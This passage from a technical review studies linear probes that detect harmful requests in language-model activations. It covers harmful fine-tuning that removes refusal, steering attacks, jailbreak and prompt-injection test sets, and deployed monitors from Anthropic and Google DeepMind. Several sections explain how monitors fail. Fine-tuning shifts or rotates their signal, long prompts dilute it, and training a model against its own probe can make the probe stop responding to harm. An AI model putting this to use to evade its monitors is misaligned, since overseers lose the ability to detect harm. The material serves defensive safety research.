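The range of 0.750 to 0.995 probably overstates how well the probes perform, because Lee and colleagues tested them on the same prompts used to fit them. A probe can memorise 400 prompts, and if fine-tuning changes each prompt's activation only moderately, the memorised boundary will still separate them.

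This also means the comparison with the word-count classifier unfairly favors the probes. The frozen probes beat the classifier's scores of 0.834 to 0.846 in 67 of 72 cases, but the classifier was tested on prompts it hadn't seen.

For Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers ran a fairer test, using separate prompts to fit the probe, set the cut-off and measure performance. After harmful fine-tuning, the frozen probe's AUROC was 0.824 to 0.942, with the low end barely above the 0.813 for word counts. In the original model, probes had scored 0.958 to 0.973 on prompts left out of fitting. Those were different prompts, so the size of the drop is approximate, but the fine-tuning seems to have worsened the probe's ranking of prompts as well as shifted its scores.

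Part of the drop may come from the loss of the refusal signal, since the probes read the last token of the prompt, where harmfulness and refusal are mixed.

### Resetting the cut-off without harmful examples

A threshold shift should be easy to repair. In the toy example, any cut-off between −1.2 and 2.4 restores perfect accuracy. A developer could find one using only harmless prompts, by placing the cut-off just above the highest score among them. This helps because a company has plenty of harmless traffic but may have few labelled attacks.

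Lee and colleagues set each new cut-off so that 95% of 100 harmless prompts scored below it, then tested it on the 200 harmful prompts and the other 100 harmless ones. The table shows the accuracy in three of the models, with the range over three training runs.

| Model | 30% of the way through the layers | 45% | 60% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.81–0.89 | 0.79–0.87 | 0.69–0.77 | 0.72–0.74 |
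| OLMo 2 7B | 0.96–0.97 | 0.88–0.91 | 0.72–0.75 | 0.63–0.70 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.84–0.94 | 0.81–0.92 | 0.45–0.73 | 0.76–0.83 |

The later layers did poorly, since flagging every prompt would give an accuracy of 0.67 on this test set. If the false-alarm rate was close to the intended 5%, the probe caught about 98% of harmful prompts at an accuracy of 0.97, but only about 20% at 0.45. The earlier layers recovered better in all three models, perhaps because weight changes accumulate from layer to layer.

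The gain was smaller on Llama's unseen prompts. *Balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of harmful prompts caught and the share of harmless ones let through, rose from 0.602 to 0.713. The recalibrated probes caught about half of the harmful prompts on average, with false-alarm rates of 4% to 9%.

Recalibrating the monitor's cut-off can also make it less accurate. In a Llama model fine-tuned only on harmless data, recalibration lowered balanced accuracy by 0.5 to 6.3 percentage points. Even when recalibration helps, it fixes only the monitor, and the model still answers the requests that the monitor flags.

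### Where refusal can be restored

To find out where the fine-tuning had broken refusal, Lee and colleagues ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same text. At one layer, they replaced the fine-tuned model's activations with the original model's, both for the prompt and for each new token of the answer, then ran the fine-tuned model's remaining layers on the result. They repeated this *patching* at different layers and recorded how often the model refused.

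In Llama 3.1 8B, patching at layer 12 restored refusal for at most 5% of AdvBench prompts, while patching at layer 15 restored it for 77% to 91%. The other models showed similarly sharp transitions at different depths. Activations from a harmless prompt did not restore refusal, so the effect depended on the content of the patch. The transition in Llama fits Reblitz-Richardson's finding that the model's decision was largely fixed by layer 16.

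Lee and colleagues tested a possible defence for companies that offer fine-tuning, and it failed. The company would freeze the layers up to the transition and let customers train only the rest, which might work if the later layers can still refuse when they receive the right activations. Lee and colleagues froze the first 18 of Llama's 32 layers and stopped at corresponding depths in the other models. After training on 100 harmful examples, each of the six models refused at most 4% of AdvBench prompts.

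When the researchers froze the earlier layers, training broke refusal in later ones instead. In Llama, the transition moved from layer 15 to layer 27 or 28. The later layers could still refuse after the original training run only because that run had disabled refusal without breaking them. Patching finds a point where intact activations are enough to produce a refusal, but every later layer must also pass the signal on, and training can interrupt it at any of them.

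Counting refusal phrases slightly understates what freezing achieved. In the frozen models, 30% of answers were neither recognisable refusals nor unsafe according to Llama Guard, compared with 7% in the unfrozen models. Two-thirds of those answers contained a legal or ethical warning.

The frozen layers also provide the clearest example of a model that represents harmfulness but doesn't refuse. Their activations for a given prompt are exactly the same as before training, so a probe there would give the same scores. Freezing the layers below a monitor could therefore keep the monitor working even when the model stops refusing.

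The researchers trained Llama on 100 examples of an ordinary task, with different shares of harmful examples mixed in. Freezing also protected refusal when the share of harmful examples was small.

| Harmful share of the training data | Refusal with all layers trained | Refusal with the first 18 layers frozen |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0–10% | 74–92% |
| 15% | 0–2% | 8–14% |
| 35% | 0–2% | 0–4% |

At 5%, the frozen model still learned the task almost as well. Freezing the same number of layers at the other end of the network preserved at most 6% of refusals, so the position of the frozen layers mattered. Freezing is a reasonable precaution for a customer whose data accidentally contains a few harmful examples, but an attacker can include more of them.

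### Adding refusal back

If harmful fine-tuning only weakened the refusal direction, adding that direction back should restore refusal. Lee and colleagues tried this at a range of strengths and layers. In Llama, the best setting raised refusal to 37%, compared with 92% in the original model. In Qwen, one setting raised it to 98%, but the model then also refused 66% of plainly harmless prompts. Some edits in the role-play experiments had a similar effect.

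Restoring refusal took more directions in Llama than in OLMo 2 13B. In OLMo, copying only the main direction of the difference between the original and fine-tuned activations restored 89% to 100% as much refusal as copying the full difference. In Llama, it restored 0% to 39% as much, depending on the layer and the training run.

Editing the weights worked better at first. A fine-tuning update is a large matrix of weight changes, and removing the two directions that accounted for most of it restored refusal rates to between 76% and 100% in the four models tested. But the repair weakened after longer training in Llama, and an attack designed with the repair in mind defeated it completely.

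### How far the directions rotate

Other studies measure how far fine-tuning rotates a model's harmfulness direction, and some report large angles. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) used 300 harmful examples to fine-tune five models that can write code. The harmfulness direction rotated by 54.4 degrees on average, and by 72 degrees in Llama 3.2 3B.

A simple rule gives a sense of what such an angle could cost. If harmful and harmless activations form two round clouds with the same spread, a probe at an angle θ to the line between their centres keeps a fraction cos θ of the separation. Its AUROC is then

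AUROC of the old probe = Φ(cos θ × Φ⁻¹(AUROC of the best probe))

where Φ gives the share of a normal distribution that lies below a given number of standard deviations. If the best probe has an AUROC of 0.98, the old probe's would be 0.88 after a rotation of 54.4 degrees and 0.74 after one of 72 degrees.

Real probes can keep more of the separation than the rule predicts. Tsatsos fitted probes to four base models and applied them unchanged to chat versions of those models and to reasoning versions fine-tuned on text written by a stronger model. The direction rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the AUROC on XSTest changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. In the reasoning models, the rule predicted that the probes would keep 82% to 86% of the separation, and they kept 88% to 98%. Models with larger rotations did not consistently lose more.

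Adding a third dimension to the toy example shows why. Suppose fine-tuning gives every harmful activation a third coordinate of 5 and every harmless one a third coordinate of 0. The difference in means changes from (3, 4, 0) to (3, 4, 5), a rotation of 45 degrees. But the old probe puts no weight on the third coordinate, so all six scores stay the same. The direction rotated because fine-tuning added a new difference between the groups without removing the old one.

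The rotation may also have little to do with harm. Tsatsos built 38 comparison directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt starts with "How", and found that they rotated by similar amounts in the reasoning models. Running the same comparison on the code models would show whether harmful training rotates the harmfulness direction more than it rotates others.

Losing refusal could by itself rotate the measured direction by a large angle. In the additive model from the section on harmfulness and refusal, the direction from accepted harmless prompts to refused harmful ones is a + b, where a is the effect of harm and b is the effect of refusal. If the model stops refusing, only a remains. When a and b are perpendicular and b is 1.4 times as long as a, the direction rotates by about 54 degrees even though a hasn't changed. Tian and colleagues fitted their probes at the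 last token of the prompt, where harm and refusal are likely to be mixed. If they also measured the angles there, some of the 54.4 degrees may come from lost refusal.

### Training defences that limit the drift

Tian and colleagues designed a defence, SafeHold, for companies that fine-tune models on customers' data. During training, it keeps the model's predictions for the first word of its reply close to the original model's on eight fixed harmful prompts. It also trains the model to write a complete refusal to each. Training on the complete refusal matters because a model can start refusing and then help anyway. In one of their fine-tuned models, this happened in 22 of the 32 cases where the model was at least 90% likely to open with a refusal.

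SafeHold cut the average success rate of harmful coding requests from 95.1% to 23.1%, and the rotation from 54.4 to 20.4 degrees. It never optimises the angle, so the smaller rotation is a side effect of preserving the model's replies. This is consistent with much of the rotation coming from lost refusal, but also with a direct effect on the harm signal.

Other defences constrain the geometry itself. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) found that the refusal direction drifted in three models even during ordinary instruction fine-tuning, mostly in the early stages, and proposed a constraint to hold it in place. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, found that ten harmful examples were enough to displace a whole subspace of refusal directions in Llama 3.1 8B. Their method adds a penalty to the training objective:

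penalty = average of ‖P(h′ − h)‖²

Here h and h′ are an activation before and after fine-tuning changes it, and P keeps only the part inside the refusal subspace. The loss penalizes any change to the refusal part but leaves fine-tuning free to change activations in other directions. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri report that the resulting models resisted attacks about as well as the originals.

The freezing experiments are a reason for caution here, since harmful training found another route when one was closed. A penalty on known refusal directions could fail in the same way against an attacker who knows about it. (The section on safeguards covers how *HARC*, which couples the harmfulness and refusal directions, fares under fine-tuning.)

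The angle is also an incomplete measure of drift, because a refusal direction can shrink without turning. If it shrank to a tenth of its length, its cosine with the original would still be 1, but the signal would be much weaker. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) therefore tracks length and angle separately. It also ablates the direction after each round of training to measure how much refusal still depends on it.

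### Telling the failures apart

A monitor can stop working after fine-tuning because its scores have shifted, because the useful direction has rotated away from the probe, or because the model no longer separates harmful from harmless requests. Each failure needs a different response, and three tests on new prompts can distinguish them.

| Problem | Old probe, old cut-off | Old probe, new cut-off | New probe |
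|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold shift | fails | works | works |
| Rotation away from the probe | fails | fails | works |
| Lost separability | fails | fails | fails |

Several problems can occur together. Tsatsos found little change in AUROC, but in the reasoning models the probes at the old cut-off flagged 38% to 68% of harmless prompts that sound harmful, up from 29% to 42% in the base models. The scores had therefore shifted too, this time upwards. Gemma 3's change from base to chat model, described earlier, is a clear case of damaging rotation.

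No study has yet found clear evidence that models lose this separability after harmful fine-tuning. Tian and colleagues trained new probes on three of their fine-tuned models and got an AUROC above 0.97 in the later layers, even though those models complied with more than 96% of harmful requests on one benchmark. They acknowledge that this result doesn't show whether a probe trained before fine-tuning would still have worked.

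Their study and the one by Lee and colleagues both included Llama 3.1 8B, and on that model the new probes did better than the frozen ones. That would suggest some damaging rotation in addition to the threshold shift, but the two groups used different prompts and different amounts of harmful training. Running all three tests on one set of unseen prompts in the same fine-tuned model would show how much each problem contributes.

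## How separability changes as models grow

Most of the models in the experiments so far have fewer than 15 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Companies keep building larger models, so the future of activation monitors depends on whether harmfulness gets easier or harder to detect in their activations as models grow. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) measured this in 20 base models from five families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters.

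### Test data with room for improvement

Public datasets were too easy for measuring how separability changes with model size. On 14 of them, a classifier that used only words and word pairs had an AUROC of 0.70 to 1.00. On half of these, a probe on Qwen2.5-7B reached 0.90 with only 32 labelled examples, which left little room for a larger model to do better.

Wu and Wei therefore built six datasets of minimal pairs, each with up to a million labelled training examples. For the *general harm* dataset, Anthropic's language model Claude rewrote requests from 31 public collections as a real person might type them, then wrote a harmless twin for each that kept as many of the words as possible. In one harmful request, the user asks for a home printer that can produce passable twenty-pound notes, and in the harmless twin the notes are stage money.

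The *jailbreak* dataset puts both requests of a pair inside the same wrapper, either one of 257 public jailbreak templates or one of four encodings, such as replacing letters with digits. The *prompt injection* dataset places the requests in material an AI agent reads, such as an email. The other three datasets concern whether a statement is true, whether an assistant has agreed with a false claim, and whether content breaks a stated policy.

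The pairs still contain some wording cues. Before editing, "never" appeared only on the harmful side in 13,896 more pairs than it appeared only on the harmless side. Editing reduced this excess to 7,377, out of about 520,000 pairs. This cue is far smaller than the full stops in AdvBench, but a probe trained on a million labels could still learn some of Claude's writing habits.

The design largely rules out refusal as the source of the signal, because base models have had no safety training and every example in the jailbreak and prompt injection sets ends with the same refusal.

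Wu and Wei compared two probes. The *last-token probe* is a logistic probe on one layer at the last token of the prompt. The *streaming probe*, a design Anthropic developed to monitor deployed models, calculates a linear score at every token from all the layers, smooths the scores and takes the highest. Because it takes the highest score, its decision boundary is not a single flat one. Most of the results below come from the streaming probe.

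On the truth task, though, the last-token probe nearly matched the streaming probe in larger models. With a million labels, the streaming probe's AUROC was 0.08 higher in the smallest Qwen2.5 model but less than 0.005 higher in the two largest. Replacing the last-token probe's linear rule with a small neural network lowered its AUROC by an average of only 0.001 across 13 models. A linear boundary therefore seems to be enough for this task, at least in larger models.

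### How the error falls with size

Wu and Wei define *probe error* as 1 − AUROC, the chance that a random harmless example scores above a random harmful one. With plenty of labels, the error in each family roughly followed

E(N) = A × N^(−α)

Here N is the number of parameters in billions, A is the error at one billion parameters, and α sets how fast the error falls. For the truth task in Qwen2.5, A is about 0.15 and α about 0.22. This gives

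E(7) = 0.15 × 7^(−0.22) ≈ 0.098

E(72) = 0.15 × 72^(−0.22) ≈ 0.059

The measured error at 72 billion parameters was 0.056. Doubling the number of parameters multiplies the error by 0.86 (2^(−0.22)). Halving the error takes about 23 times as many parameters (2^(1/0.22)).

The table applies the same formula to five of the tasks, using the constants for the streaming probe on Qwen2.5 with a million labels.

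| Task | A | α | Fitted error at 7B | Fitted error at 72B | Growth needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General harm | 0.054 | 0.412 | 0.024 | 0.009 | 5 times |
| Truth | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.098 | 0.059 | 23 times |
| Jailbreak | 0.172 | 0.207 | 0.115 | 0.071 | 28 times |
| Prompt injection | 0.093 | 0.189 | 0.064 | 0.041 | 39 times |
| Policy violation | 0.129 | 0.162 | 0.094 | 0.065 | 72 times |

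The general harm and jailbreak tasks use largely the same requests, so most of the difference between them comes from the jailbreak wrappers. At 72 billion parameters, the wrappers raise the error almost eightfold. Making the model larger also helps less with wrapped requests.

Even with errors this small, a classifier can miss many harmful requests. If the scores for harmful and harmless prompts were normally distributed with the same spread, a classifier with an error of 0.009 would catch about 85% of harmful requests while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless ones, and one with an error of 0.071 would catch only about 40% at the same false alarm rate.

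The error fell with model size in all 30 combinations of task and model family, but at very different rates. On the truth task, each doubling of model size multiplied the error by 0.76 in Qwen3.5 and by 0.93 in Ministral 3. A developer therefore can't apply one family's constants to another.

Within a model family, the law predicts the error of larger models fairly well. Wu and Wei fitted it to Qwen2.5 models with up to 3 billion parameters and used it to predict the error at 32 and 72 billion. The predictions were within 0.02 of the measured error in 15 of 22 tests, compared with 5 of 22 when assuming the error stayed the same as in the 3-billion-parameter model.

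Estimates beyond 72 billion parameters are extrapolations. For a trillion-parameter model, the formula gives an error of 0.003 on general harm and 0.041 on jailbreaks. The general harm figure is hard to take literally because a separate check disagreed with the intended label in 5.26% of those pairs, mostly because the harmful request seemed too mild or unclear. To reach an error of 0.003, a probe would have to rank the requests in nearly all the disputed pairs as Claude intended, and it might do this partly by detecting Claude's writing style instead of harm.

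### How many labels a probe needs

The second law describes how the error falls as the number of labelled examples, D, increases:

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) × B / (B + D√N)

With no labels, the last fraction is 1 and the error is 0.5, the same as guessing. As D grows, the fraction shrinks towards 0 and the error approaches E(N). The constant B, which is 112 for general harm and 2,135 for jailbreaks, sets how many labels it takes to close a given share of the gap between 0.5 and E(N). Because D is multiplied by √N, a model four times as large needs half as many labels to close the same share.

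The label law fits general harm poorly, so a developer who relied on it would collect too few labels. For Qwen2.5-7B with 920 labels, it predicts an error of about 0.04, but the measured error was 0.10. Wu and Wei also fitted a version with one more constant, which makes the error fall more gradually, and that version matches the measured error.

The measured requirements for the streaming probe show the benefit of size more directly.

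| Qwen2.5 model | Labels for an error of 0.10 on general harm | Labels for an error of 0.15 on jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 560,000 | not reached |
| 1.5B | 7,100 | not reached |
| 3B | 1,400 | 23,000 |
| 7B | 920 | 61,000 |
| 14B | 460 | 12,000 |
| 32B | 350 | 4,200 |
| 72B | 120 | 1,400 |

Larger models generally needed far fewer jailbreak labels, although the 7-billion-parameter model needed more than the 3-billion one. The drop matters because companies often have few labelled examples of a new kind of attack.

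### Size is not the same as capability

Probe error also depends on how much a model has learned, which can differ greatly between models of the same size. In OLMo 3 7B, the last-token probe's error on the truth task fell from 0.286 after 10,000 training steps to 0.111 in the finished base model. The finished 32-billion-parameter version had an error of 0.072. Training the 7B model beyond step 10,000 therefore reduced the error more than moving to the larger model did.

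The truth task partly tests knowledge. The statements in one pair differ on whether Bruce Darnell served in the United States Army or the Marine Corps, and no probe can identify the true one if the model never learned it. Larger models have learned more facts, so their lower error may not come from a more linear representation of truth. Harmfulness depends less on obscure facts, but a larger model may still understand more of the requests. The size law can't show whether error falls for that reason or because the representation becomes more linear.

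A model's size can be ambiguous. One mixture-of-experts version of Qwen3.5 has 35 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token. Its error on the truth task was 0.044, between the 0.028 that the law gives for its total size and the 0.089 for the parameters it uses per token.

A low error on Wu and Wei's test data also doesn't guarantee a low error elsewhere. Their general harm test pairs come from the same collections and the same writer as the training pairs, and the jailbreak test set takes its wrappers from the same pool as the training set. Wang and colleagues' probes were also nearly perfect on data similar to their training data, but on a 70-billion-parameter model some of them detected almost none of the harmful examples in an unseen collection.

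Tsatsos tested probes on OR-Bench, a collection the probes hadn't been trained on, and found that performance didn't improve steadily with model size. The AUROC for separating toxic prompts from benign ones that sound harmful was 0.747 in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model specialised in mathematics, 0.702 at 14 billion and 0.840 at 32 billion. The probes on the smallest and largest models both raised false alarms on 29% of the benign prompts. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but these results don't show the reliable improvement that Wu and Wei found on familiar data.

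### Whether larger models are easier to manipulate

Larger models usually have a wider residual stream, meaning they represent each token with more numbers. *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment* (Teo, Nguyen and Abdullaev, 2025) argues that this extra width makes abstract concepts easier to read and to steer.

They tested the first half of the claim on emotion instead of harm, because the smallest models had no safety-trained versions. They trained linear probes to sort prompts by positive or negative emotion, then tested them on emotions left out of training. The probes were clearly more accurate in models with more than 2,000 dimensions. But those models also had more parameters, and the comparison mixed several families, so the extra dimensions may not be the cause. Harmfulness seems to be separable with fewer dimensions. Qwen2.5-0.5B has only 896, and its fitted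 error on Wu and Wei's general harm task is about 0.07.

The mathematical part of their argument gives an upper bound on how well linear rules can fit random labels. With d dimensions and n examples, the bound is proportional to √(d/n). This bound resembles the earlier point that some flat boundary will separate almost any small training set in a wide enough space, and it doesn't show that steering works better in wider models.

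Teo and colleagues tested whether narrowing a 7-billion-parameter model would protect it from steering against refusal, but they didn't compare steering across model sizes either. In Llama 2, they inserted a layer that squeezes the activations from 4,096 dimensions to 2,048 and expands them again, then trained the model to refuse harmful requests. Steering cut the original model's refusals from 97% to 3%. Under the same steering, the narrowed model refused 95% of harmful requests, compared with 55% for a model that had the extra training but no narrowing. The effect was much weaker in Qwen2, where the narrowed model refused 23% and the model with only the extra training refused 8%.

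Narrowing may also make monitoring harder. In a two-dimensional plot of the narrowed Llama's activations, harmful and harmless prompts no longer formed separate clusters. They might still be separable in other dimensions, but if they aren't, this defence against steering would also remove the signal that a probe uses.

Direct comparisons of steering suggest that larger models are harder to push. Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, steered chat models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions about refusing. The effect shrank with size. They summarise it as

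peak effect = 0.081 + 2.4 × e^(−0.42x)

where x is the number of parameters in billions. A curve with three constants can pass through almost any three points, so the formula is little use for predicting other sizes.

Larger models may need stronger steering to produce the same effect. *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* (2025) compared Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, averaging over several behaviours. Steering had the same peak effect in both, but the larger model needed higher strengths and its text degraded less. Arditi and colleagues' ablations also worked in models with up to 72 billion parameters. Size therefore offers little protection against someone who can edit a model's activations, because they can also increase the steering strength.

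### Models that reason before they answer

Wu and Wei fitted their laws to base models processing fairly short texts, but many current models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Wu and Wei probed one such model, OLMo 3 32B Think, on the truth task. The probe's error was 0.062, slightly lower than the 0.072 for the base model, but they tested it on the statement alone, before any reasoning began.

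*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) found a usable harm signal in the prompt activations of the reasoning model Qwen3-8B-Thinking. Its detector has the same limit. As the paper acknowledges, it would miss a prompt whose harmful purpose emerges only after several steps of reasoning.

*Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues, 2026) probed the reasoning of seven models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, including two Gemma 4 models, to predict whether the model's final answer would be harmful. The probes are small neural networks, so the results don't directly test linear separability.

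Predictions from single tokens were unreliable, with the predicted probability of harm changing by 0.26 on average from one token to the next. Taking the highest value of each learned feature across tokens raised the average AUROC from 0.720 to 0.925. When Chrabąszcz and colleagues trained these pooled probes on each model's own outputs, the AUROC was 0.968 in Qwen3 4B and 0.958 in Qwen3 32B, so the larger model had no advantage.

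Probes also did worse on an unfamiliar dataset in larger models. A probe trained on WildGuardMix had an AUROC of 0.875 on Aegis in Qwen3 4B, but only 0.720 in Qwen3 32B. In the 12- and 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 models, it fell to 0.307 and 0.462, which is worse than guessing. However, a second classifier, trained on Aegis to use the rise and fall of the probe's scores, reached 0.933 and 0.907 in the same two models. The activations evidently still contained useful information that the original probe did not use correctly.

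Reading the written reasoning would miss some harmful answers, because in 3% to 12% of samples the reasoning looked safe but the final answer was harmful. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the probes caught only about 40% of the cases where the reasoning and the answer didn't match.

All of these models have public weights, and none has more than 72 billion parameters. Applying the results to the strongest commercial systems means extrapolating across differences in capability and training methods as well as size.

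### Will the separation last in stronger models?

A stronger model should distinguish harmful from harmless requests more accurately, and Wu and Wei's results are consistent with this. The error shows no sign of levelling off between the smallest Qwen2.5 model and the largest, which has 147 times as many parameters.

Disguising a request may not remove the signal, because a model has to work out what the request means before it can help. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* describes fine-tuning models to communicate in ciphers that replace individual characters. Probes trained on the original models detected harmful exchanges in cipher with an AUROC of about 0.99.

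But a model can accurately distinguish harmful from harmless content without representing the difference along one fixed direction. It could represent harm differently in each context, so that a probe trained in one context would fail in many others, even though a new probe trained in any of them would work there. Stronger models may do this more if they make more use of context, which would fit the clearer role-play reversals that Lampinen and colleagues found in larger Gemma 3 models.

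Some harm also depends on facts outside the text. A nurse and a poisoner could ask the same question about a lethal dose. If their whole inputs are identical, the model's activations are too, and no probe can distinguish them, however large the model is. If 10% of harmful requests look exactly like ordinary harmless ones, a probe can rank those no better than chance, so its error can't fall below 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. The size law has no such lower limit because the text in Wu and Wei's datasets always contains the information that determines the label.

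A developer could add facts about the user to the prompt, but the probe would then have to detect how those facts change the meaning of a request. Wu and Wei's policy violation task is a mild version of this problem, because both examples in a pair contain the same content and only the stated rule differs. In Qwen2.5, the error fell more slowly with model size on this task than on any other, although noisy labels may explain part of that.

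Training a model against its own monitor could do more damage than any of this. If a developer rewards a model for answers that a probe scores as harmless, training can succeed by making the answers safer or by changing the activations so that the probe no longer responds to harm. A larger model might have more ways to change its activations this way, because it has more dimensions in which to carry the same information. Harmful and benign answers remained separable in the fixed-probe training experiment described earlier, even though both received lower probe scores. The size law can't predict whether that would hold in a much stronger model, because Wu and Wei fitted it to models whose training never involved the probe.

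## Safeguards that depend on the directions, and what breaks them

Developers use the geometry of harmfulness in two main kinds of safeguard. Monitors read a model's activations and flag requests or answers that look harmful. The other kind trains the model so that signs of harm lead more reliably to a refusal. A change in the geometry can disable one kind and leave the other working.

### Why a probe shouldn't act alone

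Harmful requests are rare on most services, so even an accurate probe raises mostly false alarms. If 100 of a service's million requests are harmful, a probe that catches 80% of harmful requests at a 1% false-alarm rate will flag 80 harmful requests and about 10,000 harmless ones. Llorente-Saguer's optimised directions were about that good, catching 79.7% of harmful requests on average.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
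|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 9,999 | 10,079 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 989,901 | 989,921 |

Fewer than 1% of the flags are correct. A service that blocked every flagged request would block about 125 harmless requests for each harmful one. Catching all 100 harmful requests would barely help, because the 9,999 false alarms would remain. For half of the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.008%.

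A second classifier that uses more compute can lower the rate. Suppose it checks only the 10,079 flagged requests, and keeps the flag on 95% of the harmful ones and 1% of the harmless ones. That leaves 76 harmful and about 100 harmless requests flagged, and the second classifier has processed only 1% of the traffic. In practice it would probably do worse, because harmless requests that a probe wrongly flags are likely to be hard for other classifiers too. Both Anthropic and Google DeepMind have nevertheless found that such a *cascade* works well.

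### The probe in Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic's January 2026 system is designed to stop its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system developed. A Constitutional Classifier is a separate language model that Anthropic trains on synthetic examples generated from a written set of rules. The first version of the system used one classifier for prompts and another for answers, increased computation by 23%, and refused 0.38% of live traffic.

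An answer can be hard to judge without the prompt, so the newer classifiers read the two together. This halved the rate at which testers found serious weaknesses, but the classifiers needed 50% more compute. To reduce this, Anthropic then turned to a streaming probe, the design that Wu and Wei also tested.

The probe adds little computation because it reuses activations that the guarded model has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that scoring each token from all the layers of a 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model would take about 377,000 arithmetic operations. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations per token.

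During training, the probe's score at each token is the average over the last 16 tokens, so a single odd token can't trigger a flag. The deployed version uses a running average instead, which requires storing only one number between tokens.

The training labels create another problem. Each label applies to a whole exchange, but the probe has to judge the answer while the model is still writing it. A harmful exchange may begin with several harmless sentences, and a probe trained to call every token in it harmful would learn to distrust harmless openings. Cunningham and colleagues therefore give each token a different weight in the loss:

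loss = Σ aₜ × error at token t

aₜ = exp(zₜ / τ) / Σ exp(zₛ / τ)

Here zₜ is the smoothed score at token t, the sum in the second line runs over all tokens, and τ, which they set to 1, controls how strongly the weighting favours high scores. The error is the usual one for a logistic probe, log(1 + exp(−z)) if the exchange is harmful and log(1 + exp(z)) if it is harmless.

Suppose the smoothed scores at three tokens are −3, −3 and 4, so the exchange looks harmless at first and harmful at the end. The third token gets 99.8% of the weight.

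| Label of the exchange | Loss with equal weights | Loss with Anthropic's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2.04 | 0.02 |
| Harmless | 1.37 | 4.01 |

If the exchange is harmful, the weighted loss hardly penalises the low scores at the start, which were correct. If it is harmless, the loss penalises the high score at the end about three times as much as it would with equal weights. The heavier penalty makes sense because a single flag is enough to stop an answer.

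Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges in which human testers tried to get prohibited information. Smoothing and weighting each helped, and using both worked best. The probe that read every layer let about 1.4% of attacks through, nearly matching a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. But the probe raised more false alarms on legitimate scientific requests.

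### Two stages on live traffic

In the final system, the probe reads every exchange. If its score passes a cut-off, the system sends the exchange to the classifier based on Haiku 4.5 and combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The second stage still uses the probe's score because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. Their scores were less correlated than those of two external classifiers, and combining them stopped more attacks than using either alone. Cunningham and colleagues chose the mixing weights for this comparison on the test data, which favours the combinations. The bias is probably small for the probe-classifier combination, since equal weights did almost as well.

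For a month starting 1 December 2025, Anthropic ran the system on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a *shadow deployment*, which records a safeguard's decisions without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. The table compares the system with the earlier designs.

| System | Relative computing cost | Serious weaknesses per million attempts | Live traffic flagged |
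|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for both | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two external classifiers in stages | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then external classifier | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The probe-based system uses about one-fortieth as much compute as the single classifier that reads both prompts and answers. This saving is well established, but the evidence that the system is also the most robust is weaker. In about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours, testers found one serious weakness, an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions. Because they found only one, the 95% interval for the rate is wide, from about 0.1 to 28 per million attempts, and includes the rates for all three earlier systems.

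No tester found a method that got the model to answer all eight questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. Testers in Anthropic's bounty programme also found no such method against the earlier two-stage system, but experts outside the programme later found one using automated tools and a lot of effort.

The 0.05% flag rate doesn't measure how many harmful requests the system caught. Out of a million requests, it would escalate 55,000 and flag 500. If 100 of the million were harmful, at least 400 of the 500 flags would be wrong, still far fewer than the 9,999 false alarms from the probe in the earlier example.

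### Google DeepMind's probes and long inputs

A monitor also has to work on much longer inputs than most of the test prompts described so far. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. These requests are hard to detect because they closely resemble legitimate security work. The researchers trained most of the probes on short prompts and tested them on prompts of up to about a million tokens, made up mostly of code.

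A linear probe that averaged its scores over the whole prompt missed 13.7% of short attacks but 99.1% of long ones. Averaging dilutes the signal from a harmful request when the rest of the prompt is long. For example, if the request takes up 500 tokens of a 900,000-token prompt, and its tokens score 10 while all the others score −1, the average is −0.99, barely above the −1 it would be without the request.

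Taking the highest score avoids the dilution but can raise many false alarms, since a long prompt has more tokens that might score high by chance. The design that Kramár and colleagues selected is a compromise. It passes each activation through a small neural network, calculates a weighted average over every run of ten neighbouring tokens, and takes the highest average:

score of a run = Σ aⱼvⱼ / Σ aⱼ

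Here vⱼ is the score of token j, and aⱼ is a weight that the probe learns to calculate from the activation. The table compares this probe with several alternatives.

| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Overall weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average score | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 5.4% | 8.63% |
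| Selected probe | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 2.64% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 2.38% |
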